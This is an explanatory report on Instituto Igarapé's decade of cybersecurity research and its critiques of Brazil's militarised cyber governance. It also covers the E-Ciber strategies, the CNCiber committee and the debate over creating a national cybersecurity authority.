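# Instituto Igarapé's Work on Cybersecurity in Brazil and Latin America

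## The program, its people and the institutions it studies

Instituto Igarapé (Igarapé Institute) is a Brazilian think tank that works on security and development. Ilona Szabó de Carvalho, its president, and the security researcher Robert Muggah founded it in 2011, and it is based in Rio de Janeiro. Igarapé Institute's *Who we are* explains that the name means "path of the canoe" in Tupi, an indigenous language. The institute calls itself a "think and do tank", and its staff train officials and build data tools as well as publish. According to its *Annual Report Igarape 2025* (2026), it has about forty staff, and in 2025 it issued 37 publications and took in roughly US$3.1 million, about two thirds of it for particular projects. Most of its work now concerns environmental crime, forests and climate. Cybersecurity was once a higher priority, and an older description by the institute listed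 it among five areas of focus, alongside drug policy, citizen security, peacebuilding and safer cities.

The cybersecurity work began in 2012 and ran for about a decade. Brazil was building its cyber institutions in the same years, and the institute's researchers criticised how it did so, at first in papers and the press and later in meetings with officials.

### From the SecDev papers to the Digital Security Program

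In May 2012 the institute and the SecDev Foundation of Canada launched Open Empowerment, a research project on how the internet was affecting power, crime and government in Latin America. The program's first funding was Canadian, with support from the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public funder of research in developing countries. More than 40 per cent of Latin Americans were online by then, and almost two thirds of those users were under 35. OpenNet Initiative's *SecDev Group launches Open Empowerment Project in Latin America* contrasted the Arab world, where the internet had mobilised protest, with Latin America, where gangs and drug cartels were also using social media to challenge the state and target individuals.

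*A Fine Balance*, by Gustavo Diniz and Muggah, surveyed cybercrime and official responses to it across the region. It came out that June as the project's first publication. Two years later the pair wrote *Deconstructing Cyber Security in Brazil* with Misha Glenny, a British journalist who specialises in organised crime. They also made their case in newspapers and magazines, and by 2014 Muggah and Diniz were complaining in *Le Monde Diplomatique* that Brazil was betting on the militarisation of cybersecurity. The SecDev partnership led to a book of essays on five countries, edited by Muggah and Rafal Rohozinski, the chief executive of the SecDev Group. Igarapé Institute's *New volume maps out risks of digital protest and cyber war* (2016) announced the book. The two organisations were also linked through Muggah, whom the Igarapé Institute credits with founding the SecDev Group.

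In 2017 and 2018 a new team at the institute held a series of dialogues with officials, companies, academics, civil society groups and the engineers who keep Brazil's networks running. The work had a new funder, Open Society Foundations, the philanthropic network that George Soros founded. The institute published the results in a series called "Cybersecurity and Digital Liberties", later renamed the Digital Security Program. The main product of the dialogues was *A Strategy for Cybersecurity Governance in Brazil* (Hurel and Lobato, 2018), which maps Brazil's cyber institutions and lists proposals for them.

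Louise Marie Hurel led the program. She had studied international relations in Rio de Janeiro and written her undergraduate thesis on whether cybersecurity and internet governance were competing fields. She had also worked on internet governance at the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a Brazilian university and research centre. Her co-author, Luisa Cruz Lobato, had published an academic article with Kai Michael Kenkel in 2015 on how Brazil and the United States came to talk about cyberspace as a security threat.

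Under Hurel the program brought groups together and lobbied more than its predecessors had. She joined discussions at the United Nations and the Organization of American States, and ran meetings in Brazil between groups that did not much trust one another. According to RUSI's *Louise Marie Hurel*, her projects covered attacks on elections, police surveillance technology, connected devices, cybercrime, data protection and "cyber capacity building", which means helping countries acquire the people, laws and equipment to defend their networks. The program also developed a national cybersecurity portal. It had a link to the defence world through Hurel, who held a non-resident fellowship at the Brazilian Naval War College while she was at the institute, according to LSE's *Louise Marie Hurel Dias*.

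Hurel then left for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. RUSI does not give her start date, but her publications suggest she moved in late 2022 or in 2023. In September 2022 Igarapé still listed her new article on the UN talks among its own digital security items. *Raising the Political Priority of Cybersecurity in Latin America*, which she wrote with Joe Devanny of King's College London for the Council on Foreign Relations, lists her as a RUSI research fellow. It dates from 2023, since it refers to the 2022 ransomware attacks on Costa Rica as "last year". RUSI says she led the program for "more than half a decade", which would mean she started around 2017, when the dialogues began.

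Hurel still works on cybersecurity. EU Cyber Direct's *Louise Marie Hurel* describes her as a senior research fellow at RUSI who holds a doctorate from the London School of Economics and founded a network of Latin American cybersecurity researchers. She also sits on the strategic steering committee of the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), an international platform for cyber capacity building, according to GFCE's *Louise Marie Hurel*.

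### What followed at the institute

Nobody seems to have taken over the cybersecurity work. On the institute's own topic page, Igarapé Institute's *Digital Security*, the last two entries on cyber policy are a May 2022 consultation on cybercrime rules and Hurel's September 2022 article. Nothing else appears until January 2024, and everything from then to June 2025 concerns artificial intelligence or predictive software. Staff may have filed some later cyber work under another heading. But in its annual report for 2025, the Igarapé Institute also lists no cybersecurity program and no one with a digital security post. It names neither IDRC nor Open Society Foundations among its supporters, though it does not present that list as complete. A biography on the institute's website, Igarapé Institute's *Louise Marie Hurel*, still introduces her as a coordinator of the program.

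The AI work grew partly out of the old program, which had already looked at surveillance technology in policing. In February 2024 the institute published technical notes from a task force on predictive analytics. It then published *Responsible and Safe AI*, a primer for policymakers in the Global South, written with the Washington think tank New America. In December it published a manual on crime-forecasting software, which it believes police forces often deploy without enough training or oversight. Later items compare national AI policies and discuss the Chinese model DeepSeek. "AI Safety and Ethics" is now one of three lines of work within the institute's security pillar, and the institute lists AI safety in the Global South among its priorities for 2026.

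### Who does what when a government network is attacked

The program wrote mostly about institutions, and Brazil has many of them. If someone breaks into a federal ministry's servers, several bodies that answer to different superiors have a role in the response. Hurel and Lobato mapped these bodies' tasks as they stood in 2018.

The ministry's own technicians respond first. Many organisations have a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), whose members detect intrusions, contain them and restore the systems. Staff at CTIR Gov, the government's incident response centre, coordinate the response across the federal administration, warn other agencies that may be at risk and exchange technical information with CSIRTs elsewhere in the country.

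CTIR Gov belongs to the Institutional Security Office of the presidency (GSI), which advises the president on security and defence and coordinates information security across the federal government. As part of that coordination, the GSI writes the directives that ministries should have been following before the break-in. In 2018 it also oversaw the intelligence agency, ABIN, whose tasks included developing secure communications for the government.

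CERT.br does for the whole country much of what CTIR Gov does for the federal government. It is a civilian team that has operated since 1997 and serves as the national contact point for incident reports. It also trains other teams, including those in government bodies. In the ministry's case, CERT.br's analysts might notice that the same attacker was hitting banks and universities, and pass the warning on.

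The Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br, was created in 1995. It discusses and sets policy for the development of the internet in Brazil but does not handle security incidents itself. Its members come from government, business, the technical community, universities and civil society. Its executive arm, NIC.br, carries out its decisions, administers the ".br" domain names and houses CERT.br.

The Federal Police, who have a cybercrime unit, are responsible for finding the culprit. The constitution gives them jurisdiction over crimes against the federal administration and over cross-border crimes that treaties oblige Brazil to pursue.

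The armed forces' joint Cyber Defense Command (ComDCiber) has been active since 2016. It sits within the army's structure, draws officers from all three services, and plans and directs the military's cyber defence system. Under the division of tasks that Hurel and Lobato describe, the break-in would become ComDCiber's responsibility if a foreign state were behind it or if it directly threatened national security. Someone has to make that judgement early, often before anyone knows who the intruder is.

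Actual responses have been less orderly. When the hacker collective Anonymous attacked government websites in 2014 and 2016, the years Brazil hosted the World Cup and the Olympics, the military's Cyber Defense Center, the Federal Police, CERT.br and CTIR Gov all joined the response. The Olympics also had their own CSIRT, which worked with both the military and civilian teams. Hurel and Lobato were somewhat encouraged that technicians from rival hierarchies had cooperated, but they worried that the cooperation would lapse after the events.

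### The program's terms

Three terms correspond roughly to these different jobs. For Hurel and Lobato, information security is the broadest, covering the risks inherent in any information system and every kind of control against them, whether physical (such as a lock on the server room), technical, procedural or personal. Cybersecurity covers risks that exist in cyberspace or arise from it, and includes parts of information security. Cyber defence is the narrowest, covering threats that could directly affect the national security of the Brazilian state and threats from other states.

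The paper describes this distinction as a teaching device and acknowledges that the three categories overlap in practice. A stolen password at an electricity company could fall under all three. The label still matters because the armed forces handle incidents that officials class as cyber defence, while civilians can handle those classed as cybersecurity.

That is why so much of the program's writing focuses on securitisation, a term from international relations scholarship. To securitise an issue is to treat it as a threat to national security, which makes exceptional measures seem legitimate, such as secrecy, new surveillance powers and decisions by a small group. Militarisation is more specific and means assigning the tasks, money and authority to the armed forces. A government could securitise an issue without militarising it, for example by putting a civilian intelligence agency in charge.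 Hurel and Lobato thought that Brazil had done both.

They proposed thinking instead in terms of cybersecurity governance, meaning all the formal and informal institutions, rules and arrangements through which a country's many actors protect its networks. They wanted this governance to be multistakeholder, with companies, technical bodies, academics and civil society taking part in policy alongside the state. Brazil already had a model in CGI.br, which had worked this way for more than twenty years.

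### Three disputes

The program's oldest disagreement with the government is over whether the armed forces were given too large a role in cybersecurity. Officials had reasons for involving them. Brazil hosted a series of major public events between 2012 and 2016, and in 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US government contractor, revealed that the United States had been spying on the country. The program's researchers replied that espionage, terrorism and cyber warfare had during those years drawn attention and money away from threats less relevant to national security.

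Within the civilian state, the disagreement is over who should coordinate cybersecurity and who should have a say in policy. The GSI had the coordinating role, but Hurel and Lobato found no central agency with the budget and participatory methods the task required. They also saw few ways for anyone outside government to influence policy.

The program made the same demand to be heard at the United Nations, where states negotiate cyber norms, the voluntary rules of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. The main forum in Hurel's last years at the institute was the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which is open to every member state. Hurel wrote about its July 2022 session in *The Rocky Road to Cyber Norms at the United Nations*. RUSI, her present employer, has published a contrary view on how far companies, researchers and campaigners should take part in such talks. Its paper *UN Norms*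 argues that "broadening participation works against meaningful agreement" because states with advanced cyber capabilities will not discuss a fundamental part of their power with outsiders, and that China and Russia are especially resistant.

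## Did Brazil give the military too large a part in cybersecurity?

The institute's criticism of the armed forces grew out of a survey of online crime. For *A fine balance*, Diniz and Muggah (2012) reviewed literature from more than thirty countries and interviewed dozens of experts on Latin America. They concentrated on "new criminality", their term for organised criminal hacking, identity theft, advanced credit card fraud and the exploitation of children online. Older criminal groups were going online too. Dealers in Brazil sold drugs openly on Facebook and Orkut, another social network, and cartels in Mexico and Colombia used the internet to threaten journalists and bloggers.

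Cybercrime and official responses to it were concentrated in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Mexico, where more people were online. Fewer than one person in five was online in Belize, Bolivia, Cuba, Guatemala and Nicaragua. Most governments were working to establish a cybercrime law, a specialised police unit, a CSIRT and an office within the executive. Brazil had all of these except the law. Congress passed its first cybercrime legislation later that year, after someone broke into a soap opera star's email and leaked her private photographs.

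The military plays only a small part in this account. Diniz and Muggah believed that governments in the region worried less about cyberwar than about criminals out for money. They also found that nobody knew how much those criminals were taking, partly because banks and other large companies kept quiet about their losses.

### The argument of 2014

Diniz, Muggah and Glenny (2014) argued in *Deconstructing Cyber Security in Brazil* that organised crime was one of the main threats to Brazilian networks, but that the government was putting its resources into military solutions better suited to war.

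They first sorted threats by who would normally deal with them. Bank fraud, identity theft and child pornography are police matters, and drug gangs' use of the internet mostly is too. Espionage, hacktivism and attacks on infrastructure call for some mix of police, intelligence officers and soldiers. Brazil had a lot of fraud, some hacktivism and, as Snowden had just revealed, an espionage problem, but they found little evidence of cyberterrorism or cyberwarfare. Brazil had not fought a war on its own soil since 1870, and they considered the rumours in Brasília that hackers had caused a national blackout baseless.

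They then compared the army with the police. In 2010 the army had created a Cyber Defense Center, CDCiber, now part of ComDCiber. It had nearly a hundred officers trained in cybersecurity, a cyberwarfare simulator and a laboratory for analysing malicious code. The Federal Police's cybercrime unit had about twenty officers. It also ran small teams in most states, but their members were not necessarily specialists. State forces were short of equipment, money and trained investigators, and had no standard way of gathering digital evidence. Police also avoided sting operations, a basic method against cybercriminals elsewhere, because the government had not regulated such operations.

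The paper blamed this imbalance on the lack of reliable data and of a common government position, which let a few influential people and agencies set the priorities. The armed forces wanted a new role in a peaceful democracy, and the government wanted Brazil to have more influence abroad. Agencies were also competing for unpredictable budgets, which gave them reason to exaggerate the risks.

They also worried that soldiers may end up handling ordinary crimes over which they have no legal authority, because investigators often cannot tell who is behind an attack. Surveillance of protests was another concern. After the mass protests of 2013, CDCiber and the intelligence agency ABIN set up systems to monitor social media. A former commander of CDCiber had already suggested that army intelligence might alert other authorities to protests that could disturb public order. Brazil was under military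 rule until 1985, so these objections are serious however small the army's cyber budget is.

The paper called on the government to improve forensic skills in the federal and state police, coordinate the state forces better and open a public debate. It also raised the idea of recruiting Brazilian hackers.

The press articles were blunter than the paper. openDemocracy published *Brazil doubles down on cyber security* shortly before the paper came out, and Muggah and Glenny followed with a nearly identical article, *Brazil’s Cybersecurity Conundrum*. Both articles said that the Brazilian government had "outsourced" most responsibility for cybersecurity to the military, and that cybercrime was "by far the gravest risk". The paper calls crime only "arguably" the most serious risk. It puts the GSI at the top of the hierarchy, with one of the GSI's civilian departments still protecting the federal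 government's networks, although the government had announced that CDCiber would take them over. In Portuguese, Muggah, Glenny and Diniz (2014) moved the charge of securitisation into the title, *Securitização da Cibersegurança no Brasil*.

### How solid the figures are

Estimates of Brazil's losses to cybercrime are hard to reconcile. Diniz and colleagues put the cost of internet crime at about US$8 billion a year, a figure from the security software brand Norton. Brazil's banking federation reported losses of US$750 million for 2011, of which US$450 million was telephone and card fraud committed offline and only US$150 million went through internet and mobile banking. Marchiori de Assis, in *Building Cyber Operational Capabilities*, a paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, cites an estimate of around US$15 billion for the same year, a hundred times the federation's figure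 for internet and mobile banking. The estimates measure different things, since banks count their own losses and security companies try to count everyone's. No government could set a budget from them, and Diniz and colleagues concede that such numbers are at best rough approximations.

They also use CERT.br's count of reported incidents, which rose from 6,000 in 2000 to more than 466,000 in 2012. Reporting is voluntary, and the number of Brazilians online grew greatly in those years, so the count is a better guide to the direction of the problem than to its size. The officials' numbers were no more reliable. The GSI's head of information security spoke of 2,000 attacks an hour on federal networks, and CDCiber's commander of 30,000 a day on military ones. Only two had led to public leaks. The GSI official also thought that 70 per cent of the attacks on federal networks were attempts to get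 banking information from public financial institutions, which gives some support to the institute's view that the main problem was crime.

The weakest part of the paper is the budget comparison, on which the charge of misallocation largely depends. CDCiber was to receive US$60 million in 2012 and another US$200 million through 2015. The authors state in a footnote that they did not know what the police received for cybercrime, and they rely on informants who told them it was far less. Another footnote cites a press report that the government had spent only 8.9 per cent of the 2012 cyber defence budget. If that percentage applies to the US$60 million, the army's cyber project cost about US$5 million that year, and most of the money went on buildings. The authors even call the cyber budget, which was less than one per cent of a US$30 billion defence budget, "miniscule" in relation to the threats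 and doubt that it was adequate.

The comparison of staff has a similar flaw. The hundred officers at CDCiber were the core of the army's effort, but the figure of twenty for the federal unit excludes its teams around the country and all the specialists in the police forces of 26 states and the Federal District. The five-to-one ratio therefore does not measure the police's shortage of staff, though that shortage may well have been severe.

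### The case for the army

The order of events, as Marchiori de Assis sets it out, offers some defence of the military's role. The National Defence Strategy of 2008 named cyberspace as a strategic sector, alongside nuclear technology and space. A year later the Ministry of Defence put the army in charge of coordinating cyber defence, rather than creating a separate cyber force. One aim was to make Brazil less dependent on foreign technology.

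Brazil then hosted a series of mega-events: the UN's Rio+20 conference in 2012, World Youth Day and the Confederations Cup in 2013, the World Cup in 2014 and the Olympics in 2016. Each brought prominent visitors and worldwide publicity on a fixed date. A 2001 decree already allowed the armed forces to protect official and public events, particularly those that foreign leaders attended. The army also had people and a chain of command, while a federal police unit of twenty could hardly have grown fast enough to do the job instead.

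The World Cup produced 756 cyber events but no major incident. Muggah and Thompson report in *Brazil struggles with effective cyber-crime response* that Anonymous Brasil claimed to have crashed five websites at the Olympics, including those of the Games and the Ministry of Sport. This was embarrassing but did little lasting harm. These outcomes do not prove that the army was indispensable. Perhaps no capable attacker tried, or CERT.br and the companies that ran the networks would have coped without it.

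Snowden's revelations strengthened the army's case. The United States had spied on President Dilma Rousseff and on the oil company Petrobras, and police can do little about a foreign intelligence agency. Diniz and colleagues acknowledged that Brazil had no recorded case of foreign cyber-espionage before 2013, so the planners of 2008 had prepared for this kind of threat before their critics could document it. A congressional inquiry into the spying reported large cuts to the military's cyber defence budget between plan and allocation.

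In *Brazil's Cyber Strategy Under Lula*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Devanny and Buchan (2023) deny that the governments of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Rousseff deliberately favoured the military side of cyber strategy over the civilian side. Overall defence spending rose during Lula's first two terms, and armed forces in many other countries were building cyber units at about the same time. Fear of attacks on the World Cup and the Olympics also contributed to the military's larger role.

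This is a good answer to an accusation about motives, but the institute was complaining mainly about results, and a government can underfund its police without meaning to. Devanny and Buchan acknowledge that Brazil struggles with cybercrime and that the military has entrenched privileges over civilians in the defence establishment, including in cyber defence. They also describe an implicit bargain in Lula's earlier terms, in which the armed forces were well funded and stayed quiet while Lula left the defence sector largely unreformed. That sounds like a political choice, though not one about cybersecurity. The comparison with other countries is also weaker within Latin America, where in 2014, by the institute's account, only Colombia had given its armed forces a comparable role.

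The events also benefited civilian agencies. For Rio+20, the Federal Police linked its monitoring centre with the armed forces' cyber unit. For the World Cup, the police built Oracle, a system for predicting threats and profiling possible attackers. Before the Olympics, the government formed a task force that included ABIN, CDCiber and CGI.br. These examples, along with the joint response of soldiers, police and CERT.br to the Anonymous attacks, suggest that the build-up was not purely a loss for the police. But Muggah and Thompson, writing after the Games, still found no agency responsible for coordinating the whole effort.

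Even if the military had captured the cybersecurity funding, it did not keep it for long. The army warned in its 2019 management report that falling budgets could hold back its cyber work, and the Senate called the investment insufficient that December. By the end of 2020, the army had put in place only 70 per cent of the cyber defence structure it had planned to finish that year. Marchiori de Assis thinks the pandemic was probably one reason for the shortfall.

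### Fraud after the Games

Crime was the more lasting problem. In October 2016, two months after the Olympics, hackers took over all 36 internet domains of the bank Banrisul and sent its customers to fake sites. Brazilian authorities recorded more than 100,000 cases of internet-related fraud that year, a figure Muggah and Thompson consider an undercount. More than half of the attacks reported in 2015 and 2016 came from inside Brazil, where Brazilian police could investigate them.

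Later figures are much larger. Fórum Brasileiro de Segurança Pública's *Anuário Brasileiro de Segurança Pública* (2026), a yearbook of crime statistics, counts 2,261,055 police reports of fraud in 2025, or 258 an hour. The total is more than five times that of 2018. Robbery fell over the past year in every category the yearbook lists. The fraud total includes fraud committed without a computer, so it is not a measure of cybercrime.

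Narrower counts suggest that online fraud accounts for much of the growth. In the state of Espírito Santo, Instituto Jones dos Santos Neves, a research institute, found 20,115 reports of online fraud in 2024, more than twelve times as many as in 2018. Nationally, online scams rose by 13.6 per cent in 2023 and fraud as a whole by 8.2 per cent, according to Itabira Online (2024). Some of the rise may come from better labelling, because Congress made electronic fraud a distinct offence in 2021.

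Few of these reports lead to a criminal case. Fórum Brasileiro de Segurança Pública counts 63,771 criminal cases and 4,819 people in prison for fraud, against 2.26 million reports. That is about one case for every 35 reports. The ratio is crude, because cases lag behind reports and one swindler may have hundreds of victims, but even a much higher ratio would be low. The government is still trying to teach police the basics. In August 2026 Senasp (2026), the Justice Ministry's public security secretariat, was advertising a free 40-hour online course on bank fraud and digital scams.

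*Cyber Threats in Latin America*, a 2026 article, identifies criminals after money as arguably the most serious cyber threat in the region, which is close to the institute's wording twelve years earlier. Argentina and Brazil have become known for developing financial malware that criminals use at home and abroad. The article also finds no public report of any Latin American cyber force acting against criminal groups or foreign states online, and it is unclear whether these forces have the skills or legal authority to do so. Some of their work is presumably secret, but as far as outsiders can tell, ComDCiber does not make up for a shortage of detectives.

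Foreign states remain a threat too, and an army with no cyber defence would look negligent today. US forces reportedly used cyber capabilities when they seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and Lula reportedly wanted to know how Brazil's defences would hold up in a similar case.

The institute was therefore right about which threat would hurt most Brazilians, and probably right that the police were too weak to deal with it. It did not show that the army was the reason for that weakness. Reported fraud multiplied after 2018, while the army was complaining of cuts, so military spending does not explain the surge well.

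Settling the dispute would require comparing actual spending and the number of full-time specialists in the army's cyber units, the Federal Police and the state forces for each year since 2010. Nobody appears to have published these figures. The yearbook's headline figures put all public security spending at R$163.1 billion in 2025, including R$10.4 billion for the Federal Police, but do not separate out cybercrime. The states pay about four fifths of the total, so comparing only the army and the Federal Police would miss most of the policing.

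Researchers would need to compare the series with the share of online fraud reports that lead to an identified suspect. If police spending on cybercrime stalled while the army's grew, and states with more specialists solve more cases, the 2014 criticism would largely hold. If spending on both rose and fell together, taking work away from the army would do little to help fraud victims.

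## Who should coordinate cybersecurity in Brazil, and who should be heard?

In 2018, Hurel and Lobato examined who sets priorities for the police, the army, the GSI and everyone else who protects Brazil's networks. They mapped the institutions and held a focus group with technical specialists and people from government, business, academia and civil society. They do not say how many people took part or who said what, so their findings are best read as the two researchers' judgement after listening to insiders.

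They identified four problems. The first, as in the institute's 2014 paper, was securitisation and militarisation. They thought this led to the second, the exclusion of outsiders, because officials who consider a subject strategic to national security take it out of public debate. The third was a growing preference for blocking, content removal and criminal penalties. A 2015 bill, nicknamed the "spy bill", would have authorised the blocking of applications and websites, and in 2015 and 2016 judges ordered blocks on applications whose encrypted data investigators could not read. The fourth was weak coordination within the federal government, where agencies only partly carried out the GSI's directives.

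Hurel and Lobato proposed CGI.br as a model and recommended a national information security strategy, with an agency to run it. A committee like CGI.br can bring together engineers, companies and campaigners, but it has no authority over ministries, and a government body that ignores the GSI could ignore a committee too. The proposed agency might have had more authority, but Hurel and Lobato did not say where in government it should be placed, what it could order or who would pay for it. Officials were still arguing about all three in 2026.

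### The strategy of 2020

In February 2020 the government issued Brazil's first National Cybersecurity Strategy (E-Ciber 2020), which the GSI wrote to cover the years to 2023. Hurel (2021) examined the strategy in *Cybersecurity in Brazil* after three months of interviews, document analysis and fieldwork at cybersecurity meetings.

E-Ciber 2020 has three objectives: a more prosperous and trustworthy digital environment, greater resilience to cyber threats and a stronger role for Brazil abroad. Ten strategic actions fall under these objectives, and Hurel's annex breaks them down into 88 recommendations. The GSI spent seven months on the text, including 30 days of closed meetings and about three weeks of public consultation in September 2019. It received 166 contributions. Hurel credited the GSI with consulting the public on one of its documents for the first time, but complained that outsiders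 could not tell what it had done with the comments.

She judged the strategy on five dimensions of governance. Cooperation means different bodies working together, in Brazil and abroad. Coordination covers the channels, contact points and protocols they use to divide the work. Capacity building covers training, technical standards and the ability to respond to threats. Knowledge integration means combining different kinds of expertise, so that engineers, lawyers and human rights groups inform the same decisions. Sustainability covers what keeps an effort going, such as money, monitoring and public accountability.

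Hurel found the GSI's 2020 strategy, E-Ciber, most concrete on coordination. To integrate knowledge, it proposed exercises and university partnerships but didn't explain how technical and policy people would learn from each other. She considered its support for encryption perhaps its main achievement. The strategy encouraged encryption throughout society, whereas Brazilian judges had blocked WhatsApp nationwide in disputes over access to messages, and governments in Britain, the United States and Australia favoured special access for investigators. She doubted that Brazil would follow the policy in practice. Researchers had just discovered that the country's army, navy and foreign ministry had for decades used equipment with flaws that let outsiders in, supplied by Crypto AG, a company linked to the CIA.

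She mainly criticized the strategy for having no metrics, timetable or budget. She warned that without them, the government would be unable to say at the end of 2023 how much it had achieved. She also noted that the text refers to "society" but never to "civil society", although civil society groups were already training journalists and vulnerable communities in digital security.

### The attack on the Superior Court of Justice

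In November 2020, attackers used ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, to encrypt all the files of the Superior Court of Justice, the second most important court in Brazil. Hurel returns to the attack several times, and her five dimensions can be applied to it.

Hurel found that federal agencies had no established practice of sharing information about intrusions. They lacked common protocols, designated contacts and money for teams to do the work, and often did not trust one another. There were also no specific rules for sharing between government and companies, which run much of the country's critical infrastructure and may see a threat first. Banks were further ahead because a 2018 Central Bank resolution required them to develop ways of sharing incident information. CERT.br and CTIR Gov already used the Traffic Light Protocol, a colour code for how widely recipients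 may pass on a warning. Hurel thought similar levels of sharing could build trust elsewhere in government.

Coordination was even harder because the court belongs to the judiciary, while the GSI coordinated the federal administration. Hurel treats the attack as a failure of that administration and says little about the division between the two branches. Carlos Renato Braga, a director at the federal audit court, addressed that division at a public hearing in 2023. He said that the executive and the judiciary each had cybersecurity initiatives that covered only their own branch, and that someone had to lead cybersecurity for the whole country.

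Nine months before the attack, the E-Ciber 2020 strategy had given public bodies useful advice on capacity, recommending that they keep up-to-date backups in a protected place, separate from their main systems. Such backups are a basic defence against ransomware, but the recommendation had no deadline or budget, which also illustrates the sustainability problem. Responding to an attack also requires knowledge integration, because engineers can restore a server but need judges to tell them which cases are urgent and lawyers to tell them whom to notify. Brazil's data protection law, in force since that August, required organisations to report security incidents involving personal data.

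Hurel blamed the damage partly on the lack of rules for sharing information, but her evidence is thin. She mentions a failure to update systems, but does not explain how the attackers got in or identify a warning that someone failed to pass on. The attack is a better example of neglected maintenance than of the harm caused by poor information sharing.

### The case for the GSI

E-Ciber 2020 proposed that the GSI itself coordinate cybersecurity. A new law would confirm its role, create a national council with members from inside and outside government, and let the GSI run discussion groups in each sector. The government argued that many bodies were separately receiving complaints, investigating incidents and educating the public, and that they would do better under common direction, in coordination with the Ministry of Defence's work on cyber defence. The GSI had also been writing cybersecurity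 policy since 2010.

Other countries have also chosen a central body. Hurel's examples include Britain and Australia, which put their national cybersecurity centres within their intelligence systems, and Singapore, whose agency belongs to a civilian ministry.

She objected that the GSI was too small for the job and its staff largely military, and that putting it in charge of cybersecurity nationwide would reinforce militarisation and narrow the range of decision-makers. She gave no staffing figures, and the British and Australian cases suggest that a democracy can house such a centre in its security services. Her point about trust is stronger, because a coordinator relies on others to report their failures, and civil society groups were already complaining about the GSI's secrecy and military agenda.

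An official in the presidency later came close to her view on capacity. In December 2024, the representative of the president's chief of staff told CNCiber, a national committee on cybersecurity, that there was no doubt Brazil needed a body with more capacity than the GSI had, according to the committee's minutes, *Ata da 4ª Reunião Ordinária* (2024).

### Hurel's recommendations and the portal

Hurel ended her paper with six recommendations. She wanted an annual public report on the strategy's progress, and channels to civil society groups that recognised their experience in training. She urged the government to share incident information with companies more effectively and to write rules for disclosing software flaws. She wanted the GSI to communicate better with campaigners and academics, and to assess its own capacity before taking on a larger role. She also asked the government to reconsider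 the timing of a cybersecurity law, or whether it needed one, because politicians might confuse the subject with disinformation. This is hard to reconcile with her and Lobato's earlier call for an agency, since Brazil cannot create an autonomous regulator without a law.

The paper was part of the Brazilian Cybersecurity Portal, a website that the institute launched in April 2021 after more than two years of work. Hurel (2021) told colleagues in *Launch of the Brazilian Cybersecurity Portal* that the portal brought together 78 documents and 104 initiatives, with an interactive map of the bodies involved and a timeline covering more than 20 years. Newcomers could use it to find out which Brazilian institutions did what, which no government site had offered.

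The portal also carried a call to action, which the institute drew up with experts from several sectors in 2020 and 2021. Contributors took part in meetings and answered a survey, according to Igarapé Institute's *Portal Brasileiro da Cibersegurança*. Igarapé Institute's *Risks and Recommendations* calls the document "Mapping Digital Risks" and describes it as a guide to the next decade's main threats and ways to reduce them.

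The portal is online in 2026, but the institute seems to have stopped updating it. Its strategy page still presents the 2021 analysis of E-Ciber 2020, which a new strategy has replaced.

### A committee and a second strategy

In 2023 the Gabinete de Segurança Institucional (GSI) drafted a law to create a national committee, a regulatory agency and a crisis cabinet. It held a hearing that June and received 281 contributions. *Relatório da Audiência Pública* (GSI, 2023) records that staff answered each one individually. This was a clear improvement on 2019. Staff judged 49 per cent unsuitable, often because the suggestion belonged in later regulations, and accepted 28 per cent in whole or in part. None of the 15 invited speakers came from a digital rights group. The GSI sorted the contributions by sector, with a category for friendly nations but none for civil society organisations.

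That December a decree created the National Cybersecurity Committee (CNCiber), but not the agency. The GSI chairs the committee, which has 16 government members and nine others, three each from civil society, scientific institutions and business. One of the government seats belongs to CGI.br, whose own members come from several sectors, so the count slightly understates outside representation. The government still has a comfortable majority, and the committee only gives advice.

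At its first meeting, in March 2024, the committee set up a 14-member group to revise the national strategy. CNCiber's *Ata da 1ª Reunião Ordinária* (2024) lists CGI.br as the group's coordinator and four of the other members as representatives of civil society, science and business. The GSI, which had written E-Ciber 2020, was not in the group. The group is the closest the government has come to what Hurel and Lobato proposed in 2018.

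The GSI had a say later, when its representative, as chair, proposed changes to the group's draft in the full committee in December 2024. Members also discussed a public consultation, but agreed only to suggest that the ministerial chamber for foreign relations and defence consider one. Although outsiders had joined the drafting group, the committee had not guaranteed the wider public even the three weeks for comment it had in 2019.

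The government issued the result, E-Ciber 2025, by decree in August 2025. It contains 40 actions under four headings, which the Brazilian government (2025) summarises as protecting and educating citizens, securing essential services and infrastructure, cooperation, and national sovereignty. Hurel would have recognised much of the wording. The cybercrime clauses in *Decreto No 12.573 de 4 de agosto de 2025* promote more effective operations, encourage training for the police and prosecutors, and stimulate better channels for reporting crimes, but they don't specify an amount of training or a deadline for it.

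A separate national plan is meant to supply the detail. CNCiber (2025) set up a group to write it, with actions for 2025 to 2027 and for 2028 to 2031. By March 2026, members had collected 127 initiatives from individual agencies and added 18 longer-term ones (CNCiber, *Ata da 9ª Reunião Ordinária*, 2026). The government bodies involved still had to agree to the plan before publication, and federal auditors had circulated a draft report proposing to order its publication. The committee's leadership had conceded in 2024 that the plan for the first year would merely list things agencies had already budgeted for.

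The committee was also building a maturity model, CIMBRA, to measure progress. It grades cybersecurity from level 0 (initial) to level 5 (advanced). The national version covers 92 aspects, which assessors check against 411 pieces of evidence, and a second version is for individual institutions. As of March 2026, the developers planned to run two pilots and then a first full national assessment in the second half of the year, possibly alongside a third review using Oxford University's model. This would provide some of the metrics Hurel wanted, showing whether Brazil was better protected, though not necessarily whether the strategy was the reason.

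Her recommendation on sharing information has progressed more slowly. In May 2025 CNCiber created a group to write a guide to setting up information-sharing centres, where organisations in the same sector exchange warnings (CNCiber, 2025). A guide may help organisations that want to share information, but it does not require any ministry or company to report anything.

### The missing authority

Brazil still had no national cybersecurity authority. A second CNCiber group, which again did not include the GSI, spent much of 2024 designing an agency with almost 700 posts. The chief of staff's representative told the committee it was perhaps the worst moment in more than twenty years to propose a new body. He also worried about the cost of imposing duties on companies, and the Central Bank feared conflicts between regulators.

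The GSI then proposed giving the job to Anatel, the telecommunications regulator. In December 2025 CNCiber voted on each option separately, according to its *Ata da 8ª Reunião Ordinária* (2025). Members backed a new regulatory agency by 20 votes to none and Anatel by 18 to two, so most supported both. Several would have preferred a new agency but did not believe the government would pay for one. Anatel had a protected budget, offices throughout the country and experience of regulating security in its own sector. Members also pointed to the national data protection authority, which after five years had still not written most of its regulations.

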